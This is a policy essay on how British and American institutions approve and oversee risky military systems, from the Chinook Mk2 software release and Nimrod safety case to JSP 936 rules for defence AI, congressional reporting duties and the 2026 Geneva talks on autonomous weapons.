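In the early 1990s Boeing rebuilt the Royal Air Force's Chinooks to a new standard, the Mk2. The upgrade included FADEC, a digital system that controls both engines. Engineers at Boscombe Down, the Ministry of Defence's aircraft testing center, had to advise whether the helicopter was ready for squadrons. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 1993 the engineers said they couldn't support the helicopter's release. They could not verify the FADEC software or adequately measure its unpredictable behavior, and they called the risk "unquantifiable". *Computer Weekly* later reported that a contractor had found nearly 500 anomalies in less than a fifth of the code, although an anomaly can be as minor as a mismatch between the code and its documentation.

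The engineers also recommended that, if the release went ahead, crews make extra checks before takeoff and land as soon as possible if an engine behaved oddly. They proposed limiting the helicopter's weight to 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could still land if one engine failed. On November 9, 1993, Sir Donald Spiers, the procurement official responsible for aircraft, issued an interim release that made the engineers' precautions compulsory, and the RAF then cleared its squadrons to fly. The weight limit helped only if a single engine failed, and both engines depended on the software that nobody had verified.

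The RAF badly needed the helicopters because the upgrade had taken many out of service and some came back late. Shortly after the June 1994 crash, a senior RAF officer complained in a draft memo that Boscombe Down's stance "contrasts sharply with the considerable efforts being made by the front line". The officer was clearly treating a safety objection as a lack of effort, though the source for the memo is Campaign4Change, a blog that supports the pilots' families.

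Boscombe Down's pilots stopped test flights of the Chinook Mk2 at the start of June 1994, while squadrons kept flying it. Under the ministry's rules, a pause in testing did not cancel a release. That rule has some logic, because test pilots deliberately approach an aircraft's limits and squadrons stay within them. But it does not easily explain why squadrons kept flying after a message that Boscombe Down sent on June 2. According to a High Court judgment quoted in West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*, the message stated "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown". HC2 is the RAF's name for the Mk2.

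On the evening of 2 June 1994, a Chinook Mk2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Its 25 passengers worked in security and intelligence in Northern Ireland.

Nobody has established that the software caused the crash. The helicopter carried no flight recorders, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The civilian investigator found signs that both engines had been working normally, and no evidence of a fault that could have contributed, except possibly in a radar altimeter. But he said he could not confirm that the helicopter had been fully serviceable. Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011) records that Liam Fox, then defence secretary, told Parliament in 2011 that the exact cause would never be established.

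### The pilots and the families' campaign

RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The RAF's board of inquiry made no such finding, but two senior commanders who reviewed its report overruled it in 1995 and declared both pilots grossly negligent. A parliamentary committee objected in 2000 that these commanders were also responsible for keeping the Chinook Mk2 in operation. It also found the ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing. When officials first took the case to the defence secretary, they did not tell him that the board and the commanders disagreed.

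Philip and colleagues recommended setting the finding aside, and Fox did so in 2011. He said at the time that the review did not support allegations of a cover-up of technical faults. He has since changed his mind and says the ministry may have misled him and the review team, according to Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash*.

The families now want an independent review of the decision to let the helicopter fly. In July 2026 the High Court refused to hear their challenge because it came too late, and did not rule on their evidence. West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on* reports that they plan to go to the European Court of Human Rights. Their campaign has sent the ministry 225 questions, and by July officials had recalled about 280 files from the archive to look for answers.

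The families are a party to the dispute, and some of the documents they cite may have innocent explanations. But a review could be useful even if the cause of the crash remains unknown. Officials released the Mk2 seven months before the crash, so a reviewer can judge that decision by what the officials knew then.

### The Nimrod safety case

SPE, an engineering society, recounts that the Nimrod entered service in 1969 and that engineers added in-flight refueling equipment during the Falklands War of 1982. On September 2, 2006, shortly after a Nimrod refueled over Afghanistan, leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe and caught fire. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls the loss "a pure technical failure".

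The aircraft already had a safety case, an assurance case limited to safety, meant to find dangers like this one. BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team had written it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called their work "lamentable". It found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports. The long record of safe flying was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft flew without the refueling equipment for the first 13 years.

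Haddon-Cave linked these failures to financial pressure and reorganization. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry merged the three services' support organizations and told the new one to cut its costs by 20 percent. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that in the 1990s an officer had to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 had to be on top of the budget. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, written by a campaigner who also supplied evidence on the Chinook, argues that the worst cuts came earlier. It cites three consecutive cuts of 28 percent to the airworthiness budget from 1991, which would total 63 percent if each applied to what remained. These figures need independent confirmation. If confirmed, they would strengthen the link between budget cuts and safety failures, even if Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people.

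Military AI makes unverifiable software and superficial safety cases more likely. Programmers wrote the Chinook's software line by line, and Boscombe Down still couldn't verify it. Engineers can check much less of a neural network, so testers will probably tell officials more often that a risk is unquantifiable. A project team can also produce a thick safety case for a targeting model without anyone having looked hard for its faults. The comparison with aircraft is less useful for AI systems that retrain or remember, because they can change after they are assessed, unlike the layout of an aircraft's fuel pipes.

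### The Military Aviation Authority and the duty holders

The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority opened in 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, audits the organizations that design, maintain and operate aircraft, and can restrict or suspend their activities. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which is outside the Army, Navy and RAF chains of command but still inside the Ministry of Defence.

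Duty holders serve in the commands that operate the aircraft. In the RAF, the commander of an air station is usually the delivery duty holder, a more senior commander is the operating duty holder, and the head of the service is the senior duty holder. In the American system, an acquisition official accepts the risk, and the severity and probability of the hazard determine which official it is. A British duty holder commands many of the people who will fly in the aircraft, and so has a stronger reason than an acquisition official to care about both the danger of flying a faulty helicopter and the consequences of not having one.

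A duty holder has to show that the risk to life is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. "Tolerable" sets an upper limit, which Britain's civilian safety regulator suggests should be one death a year per 1,000 workers and one per 10,000 members of the public. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) says that "reasonably practicable" lets the person responsible weigh a risk against the "trouble, time and money" needed to control it. British courts require a safety measure unless that burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

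Suppose 200 people regularly fly in a helicopter fleet, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. That risk is within the limit for workers and means one death every ten years on average. New engine software would halve the risk for 20 years, and so prevent one death. British officials commonly value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. If the software costs £3 million, the duty holder should buy it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If it costs £100 million, the duty holder can refuse and keep flying. But if each person's risk were 1 in 500, the duty holder would have to stop routine flights until the risk came down, whatever the cost.

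The calculation requires a numerical estimate of the risk, which Boscombe Down could not provide in 1993. A duty holder who is told today that a risk is "unquantifiable" should include that uncertainty in the safety case, but no formula shows how much uncertainty is too much. The time a repair takes also counts against it, so a commander under attack can argue that a six-month repair is not reasonably practicable.

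### How a concern reaches someone who can stop flying

Suppose a mechanic notices that an engine surges without recording a fault. The mechanic files a safety report, which goes to the station and to the engineers responsible for that type of aircraft. The station commander can stop flights the same day. A commander who can't reduce the risk enough to meet both tests must refer it to the operating duty holder, who may refer it to the head of the service and, as a last resort, to the defence secretary. The mechanic can also report confidentially, outside the chain of command.

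In 1993 Boscombe Down's engineers advised a project team whose job was to deliver the helicopter. A second reporting route makes it harder for one reluctant manager to block a warning. In the earlier example, a warning that had to pass through four people reached the top 41 percent of the time. With two independent routes of that length, it would reach the top about 65 percent of the time.

The routes are not fully independent, because many of the regulator's staff are serving officers who may later return to the commands they inspect. But British officers have used the power to stop flying. In April 2014 the RAF grounded the gliders that train its teenage cadets because it doubted their airworthiness, and it took about two years to announce a plan for a smaller fleet. The gliders weren't needed for military operations, so the case doesn't show whether an officer would ground something that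 troops depended on.

### Watchkeeper

Watchkeeper, an uncrewed Army surveillance aircraft based on the Israeli Hermes 450, is a harder test of the regulatory system. It took off and landed automatically using conventional software. The ministry ordered 54 from Thales in 2005 and expected them in service in 2010. The Army received permission to fly them only in 2014, used them briefly in Afghanistan that year, and declared the full Watchkeeper system ready in late 2018.

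Producing and checking the safety evidence caused part of the delay. The regulator can't be responsible for all of it, since the program was already late when the regulator opened. Faults in the aircraft and slow work on its technical documents also contributed, and public records don't show how many months each cause added.

At least five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018, all after the release. In the 2014 crash, the crew had switched on an override that disabled some of the aircraft's protections, and the software wrongly registered that the aircraft had landed. Two aircraft fell into the sea off Wales in early 2017 after their airspeed sensors gave false readings. In 2018 an aircraft aborted its landing and began to climb, as designed. The operator thought it was running off the runway and cut the engine, and the aircraft hit a tree near a primary school.

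None of these crashes is known to have injured anyone. Restrictions on where Watchkeeper could fly probably did more to prevent injuries than the certification of its software, because they kept it mostly over the sea, military ranges and thinly populated land. Luck may also have helped. With no injuries in only five crashes, the chance of injury per crash could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Certification may have prevented other crashes, but there is no way to count them.

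The delay did less harm than it might have because troops in Iraq and Afghanistan already had a similar drone, the Hermes 450, which the Army had leased under an urgent purchase and flown since 2007. But the ministry spent more than £1 billion on Watchkeeper and got about 11 years of service from it, when it would have had almost 15 if the drone had entered service in 2010 and retired on the same date. Defence Secretary John Healey announced its retirement in November 2024, saying that technology had overtaken it, and it left service by March 2025.

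Regulation therefore probably limited the harm from a drone that kept crashing, but also delayed its release while it was aging quickly. Releasing the aircraft earlier, with stricter limits on where it flew, might have achieved a similar level of safety sooner. The regulator's current approach is closer to this. For uncrewed aircraft that don't need full certification, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) bases the required evidence on the danger to other people, the aircraft's technical features and its planned use. A small drone flown over an empty range, for example, needs much less evidence than one flown over a town.

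In the same notice, the Military Aviation Authority advises on AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. Early machine-learning models should stay fixed once built into an aircraft, and conventional software should keep the aircraft within safe limits if the model makes a mistake. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should get the regulator's agreement on how to show that the AI is safe. The regulator warns that nobody can test AI in every foreseeable condition, and suggests manual overrides and "kill switches" for drones that learn during use. Given the crashes of 2014 and 2018, testers should check that crews can use these controls without making an accident more likely.

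### JSP 936 and approval by level of risk

Much military AI is not used in aircraft, so the aviation rules don't cover it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) applies to AI across the ministry, from personnel software to weapons. The latest public edition dates from November 2024, and the ministry had promised to review it within two years. Each project team rates its project's "ethical risk", which includes physical harm, unfair bias and unreliability, by combining impact and likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the project.

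| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organization running the project |

The rating uses residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". This could be a serious weakness when the main safeguard is a person. Suppose a targeting program would be a severe risk on its own, but the project rates it as moderate because an officer will check every target. The organization that wants the program can then approve it. If the officer turns out to have 20 seconds per target, the safeguard is not working as intended and the approval came from too low a level. Projects could avoid this by testing how many planted errors officers catch before setting the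 rating. JSP 936 does, however, give special attention to AI in weapons and to contentious uses, which projects must refer to the ministry's AI policy unit.

JSP 936 allows an AI system to replace a person or an older machine if the AI system is at least as safe. Suppose soldiers mistake 2 percent of friendly drones for hostile ones. If a model makes no mistakes in 149 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 2 percent. But a model with the same error rate as soldiers could still be more dangerous, because soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another and 500 copies of the model can all make the same mistake on the same evening.

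JSP 936 imposes a stricter duty to stop than any the Chinook's testers had. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the ministry must halt the system safely. It must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the appropriate level has reviewed it. But JSP 936 doesn't name the person who must give the order. It also describes itself as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

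### Whether the responsible officers are independent

Every major organization in the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers must ensure that their organization's AI projects have proper safety and ethical checks. Each organization's board sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can examine.

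The officers are not independent of the command that wants the system. JSP 936 expects the role to involve the head of the organization or its senior duty holder. If the Army wants an AI gun, someone near the top of the Army is responsible both for getting it and for checking that it is acceptable. The officer must also manage any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness, which follows the logic of the duty holder. But a pilot with doubts about an aircraft can also go to the aviation regulator, while JSP 936 creates no comparable body that could suspend a targeting program.

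The outside checks that JSP 936 does provide are weaker. It recommends but does not require independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects. The ministry's ethics panel includes outside experts, but *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by CDEI, a government advisory body that worked with the ministry, describes the panel as advisory, with no formal power to make decisions.

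Command pressure exists in Britain too. In June 2026, the defence secretary and the Ministry of Defence's senior leaders wrote to all staff in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* that it was important to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. A responsible officer who halts a popular program would have to explain the decision to some of the people who signed that letter.

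The ministry could give the Defence Safety Authority the power to suspend any AI system that selects or recommends targets, and let operators report faults to it directly. The authority would need staff who understand both machine learning and targeting, and it would have to work much faster than the Watchkeeper program did. A commander could keep using a system within stated limits while the authority investigated, as long as those limits did not depend on the part of the system in doubt.

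## What legislatures and treaty talks can compel

A legislature can make a defense department report a decision, run a test or meet a condition before the department gets more money. It can also prohibit a use outright, but it can't run the counter-drone gun's trials or decide which base needs the gun most. One treaty also requires governments to check whether new weapons are lawful. These tools differ most in what happens if officials do nothing.

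| Tool | Example | What sets it off | Who receives the information | If officials ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notice of a waiver for an autonomous weapon | The Pentagon waives a senior review | Defense committees of Congress | Nothing happens automatically |
| Required test | Operational test of a major program | The program wants to go beyond a small first production run | Defense secretary and Congress | Full production can't lawfully begin |
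| Funding condition | The certificate for the Sergeant York gun | The program needs its next year's money | Congress | The money doesn't arrive |
| Prohibition | Proposed ban on AI deciding to use a nuclear weapon | Someone attempts the forbidden use | Nobody, unless someone reports it | A superior, investigator or court has to act |
| Legal review | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | A government develops or buys a new weapon | Usually only that government | The state breaks the treaty, perhaps without anyone knowing |

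Congress would fund the Sergeant York only if Weinberger signed a certificate, so the program would have lost its funding if he had done nothing. Missing a report deadline doesn't automatically block the policy in question. In May 2026 the Pentagon's test office still hadn't sent Congress an overdue report on cuts to its staff, and the cuts stayed in place. Congress can respond with hearings, subpoenas or a smaller budget, but these take time and usually a majority. A single member has less power. Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the revision of Directive 3000.09 and told NOTUS about a week later that he had received no reply.

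Funding conditions are powerful, but cutting off money for a gun also hurts the soldiers who need it. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 includes a milder version that restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). This penalizes the officials who are late without affecting the equipment, though an official under pressure to deliver a weapon may decide to accept a few canceled trips.

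### The duty to report waivers

In section 1061 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver of the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the requirement is now section 130g of Title 10 of the U.S. Code.

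Suppose the army wants the gun to fire at people climbing a base's fence, and the deputy secretary waives the senior review on March 1. The committees may not hear of it until March 31. A waiver issued on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran could have covered a month of strikes before Congress had to know. Members would learn why the Pentagon skipped the review, but the notice doesn't have to include test results or known faults, such as the gun making mistakes at dusk.

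A bigger gap is that only a waiver triggers the reporting duty. If the army classifies the gun as semi-autonomous, or never asks whether it needs a review, it has no waiver to report. The duty also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't escape it by renaming the policy. But it could avoid most notices by exempting more weapons in the revision that Trump ordered.

The notice must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex. Section 1061 doesn't require anyone to publish the notice. The general law on publishing reports to Congress, which POGO cites in its dispute over the test office's reports, might cover the unclassified part, but the Pentagon could argue that a notification is not a report. If no notice appears in public, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon issued no waivers or reported them privately.

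The same section also requires the Pentagon to cover legal reviews in its reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports have been mandatory since fiscal 2025.

### The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2027

The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each proposed stronger reporting requirements in their versions of the next defense policy act. The table compares what MeriTalk and NOTUS report about the two bills.

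| Subject | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A program to find, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department | Reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons |
| Safety tests | Nothing reported | The Pentagon must share details of its AI safety testing with Congress |
| Human judgment | Nothing reported | No use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
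| Nuclear weapons | Nothing reported | No use of AI to decide whether to use them |

The House program would cover far more systems. It would deal with problems from development, testing and buying as well as use, so it could include a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. But the published descriptions present it as a program for the department's own use and mention no duty to tell Congress about each incident. The House committee also paired it with a framework for deploying AI models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. That pairing makes much more sense if fault reports can slow a deployment than if they go into a separate database.

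The Senate's incident reports would cover only autonomous weapons and would leave out most of the military AI that now influences targeting. A strike like the one on the school in Minab wouldn't require a report, because people launched the missiles. Under the House program, officials could record such a strike as an AI incident, but they could also call it a database error and leave it out.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose the army's guns wrongly fire at friendly drones 500 times in a year, and units report 20 percent of them. Congress sees 100 incidents. The next year, engineers cut wrong firings to 250, and better training raises the reporting rate to 60 percent. Congress now sees 150 incidents and may conclude that the guns have become more dangerous. A commander who punishes units for bad news could make reports fall even as wrong firings rise. Legislators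 need to know how many friendly drones passed the guns, and what share of the wrong firings the units reported.

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Senate's rule on human judgment covers the planning of attacks, so it could apply to Agent Network, which may not count as a weapon system. Putting the rule into law would also stop the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board from waiving it. But NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The Pentagon could say that an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target has exercised an appropriate amount of judgment. Congress could make the rule testable by requiring the Pentagon to measure and report how many planted errors reviewers catch.

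Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill 18–9 in June, MeriTalk reported, but on July 14 the full Senate voted 50–46 on starting debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own bill on July 22, by 219–206 according to MeriTalk or 216–212 according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the committee, expected the policy bill and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts about whether lawmakers would back the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The text still seemed unsettled, so negotiators could still drop or weaken any of the AI provisions.

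If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in early January, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that Senator Jack Reed, who criticized the cuts to the test office, is in line to chair the Senate committee. A hostile chair can call officials to a hearing over a missing report, so even the existing duties may become harder to ignore.

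### Legal reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has more than 170 parties. Under Article 36, a party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers should therefore review the weapon before any unit receives it.

Article 36 doesn't mention reliability or prescribe any tests. Reliability matters because the protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military target. To judge that, a lawyer needs to know how often the gun hits something else, and under what conditions. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and a lawyer who receives only an average result can't tell whether the gun fails more often in some conditions than in others.

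Lawyers and testers also worry about different mistakes. The laws of war protect civilians from attack but don't protect an army's own drones, so the gun's errors at dusk might not make it unlawful. The lawyer would care more about where stray bullets land and whether the gun mistakes civilian aircraft for targets. The army may not have tested for either. A favorable legal review therefore isn't evidence that the gun is safe for the soldiers around it. A gun that is lawful on an empty range may also need another review before the army puts it beside a town.

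Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden are among the states known to run such reviews regularly. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Most parties have never publicly described a procedure, and some may not have one.

Even governments that publish their weapons review procedures rarely publish the results, and Article 36 doesn't require them to. A review can reveal what a weapon does, when it fails and how the military plans to use it. It may also contain a manufacturer's secrets and confidential legal advice. A 1990 American review of open-tip sniper bullets is public, and those bullets still behave as they did when the lawyers examined them. Retraining can change how an AI gun behaves, so a published review could mislead readers after the first retraining unless it identified the version it covered.

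A government that skips the review breaks the treaty, but no international inspector checks. Other states will probably notice only if the weapon causes visible harm, and even then they may not learn whether the lawyers approved it, warned against it or never saw it.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on "elements" for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

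Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarized the elements at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They require human judgment and control as needed to comply with the law, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Users must also be able to understand the weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. They cannot do so without some testing, but his summary included no test criterion, confidence level or minimum number of trials.

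The experts had earlier considered more concrete limits. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, includes limits on a weapon's targets, operating time, operating area and number of engagements, as well as language on deactivating it. Some of these provisions may not be in the final version. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final version left out important paragraphs.

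If those limits survived, they would require fairly little of the United States on paper, because Directive 3000.09 already has similar limits on the time and area of an attack. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, which it couldn't do alone with a binding protocol.

The agreed description of an autonomous weapon may be stricter than the American one. According to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or main function. It would probably cover a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself, even if the owner planned to keep an operator in charge. American policy can treat the same drone as semi-autonomous.

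He also said that a weapon used against a "specific group of targets" stays outside the description only if the people planning the attack identified the group themselves, such as one particular formation of tanks. If they tell a drone swarm to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the swarm chooses its targets and counts as autonomous. This addresses part of the American problem of target groups, but it doesn't settle what happens when the chosen formation scatters before the drones arrive.

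### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Their positions were far apart.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Guidelines instead of binding rules, after up to five more years of talks |
| Russia | No new restrictions; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| Israel | Existing law is sufficient |
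| Turkey | Accepts the experts' text, but not as a step toward a binding instrument |
| China | Further development of rules, by consensus and within the convention |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate now, decide later whether the result is binding |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |

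The entry for the three European powers comes from a Human Rights Watch official quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) instead counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France and Germany may have preferred binding rules but proposed the compromise because they expected other countries to block such rules.

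The conference ended early on November 21 with a new mandate for the experts. They will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and are expected to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The mandate keeps the two-year timetable the chair had proposed, but not his goal of negotiating a binding protocol. Procedural disputes also prevented a formal review of the existing protocols. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* says some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections. The conference therefore created no new duty to test, limit or deactivate any weapon.

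Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. They couldn't outvote the others, because the convention works by consensus. If each of 128 members independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners accuse some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. But the rule also keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks, and an agreement without them would leave many of those weapons unregulated.

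Supporters could take the negotiations elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for talks on an instrument. Countries that wanted to ban landmines left the consensus process in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty. WGCU notes that the United States never joined it but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks, so a treaty may influence states that never join. A treaty may also lose members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

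The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. They are right that it prohibits a commander from attacking civilians with any weapon, however the weapon chooses its targets. But it gives officials little help in deciding how many trials a weapon needs or whether a soldier must be able to switch it off. The Red Cross thinks the law doesn't adequately address the specific risks of these weapons. Non-binding guidelines could address some of these questions and might be ready sooner than a treaty, though a government under attack could drop them as easily as its own policy.

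Compliance with a binding rule would also be hard to check. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse, but a gun looks the same whether or not it needs a soldier's approval for each shot, and a software update can add or remove that requirement overnight. Turkey said the experts' text shouldn't require states to share source code or training data. Without access to either, inspectors would have to watch demonstrations that the owner arranged.

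### Secrecy, late reports and the executive's own data

Secrecy protects operations. If the Pentagon published the gun's problem at dusk, an enemy would know when to attack, and even a waiver notice could reveal that a new weapon exists. Members of Congress can receive such details in classified form, but they can't discuss a classified fault with outside engineers or use it to win support from voters, as critics of the Sergeant York did with its public test results.

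The case for secrecy also weakens with time. Once every unit has the repaired gun, an enemy gains little from learning about the old fault. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish a short account of each serious incident after the repair, or after a fixed period unless an official renews the secrecy in writing. Without a deadline, a department can keep an embarrassing report secret long after the danger has passed.

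Late reports are a particular problem for software. If a contractor updates the gun's model every month, an annual report covers twelve versions, and Congress may be debating a fault that no longer exists while unaware of one that appeared last week. Reporting every update would give the committees too much to read. A sensible rule would require a report when an event calls the original approval into question, such as a death, a wrong firing or a suspension of use, with a short notice due within days and a full explanation later.

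Every tool in this section also depends on what the executive chooses to record. The Pentagon decides whether a weapon needs a waiver and whether an accident counts as an AI incident, and a government's own lawyers usually rely on its own tests. More reports won't fix this if they all come from the same records. An outside auditor with a security clearance could check some of those records without making anything public. Suppose units leave a fifth of wrong firings out of their incident reports. An auditor who picks 20 wrong firings at random from the guns' automatic logs and looks for each one in the reports has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Congress would first have to require those logs and give the auditor the right to read them.
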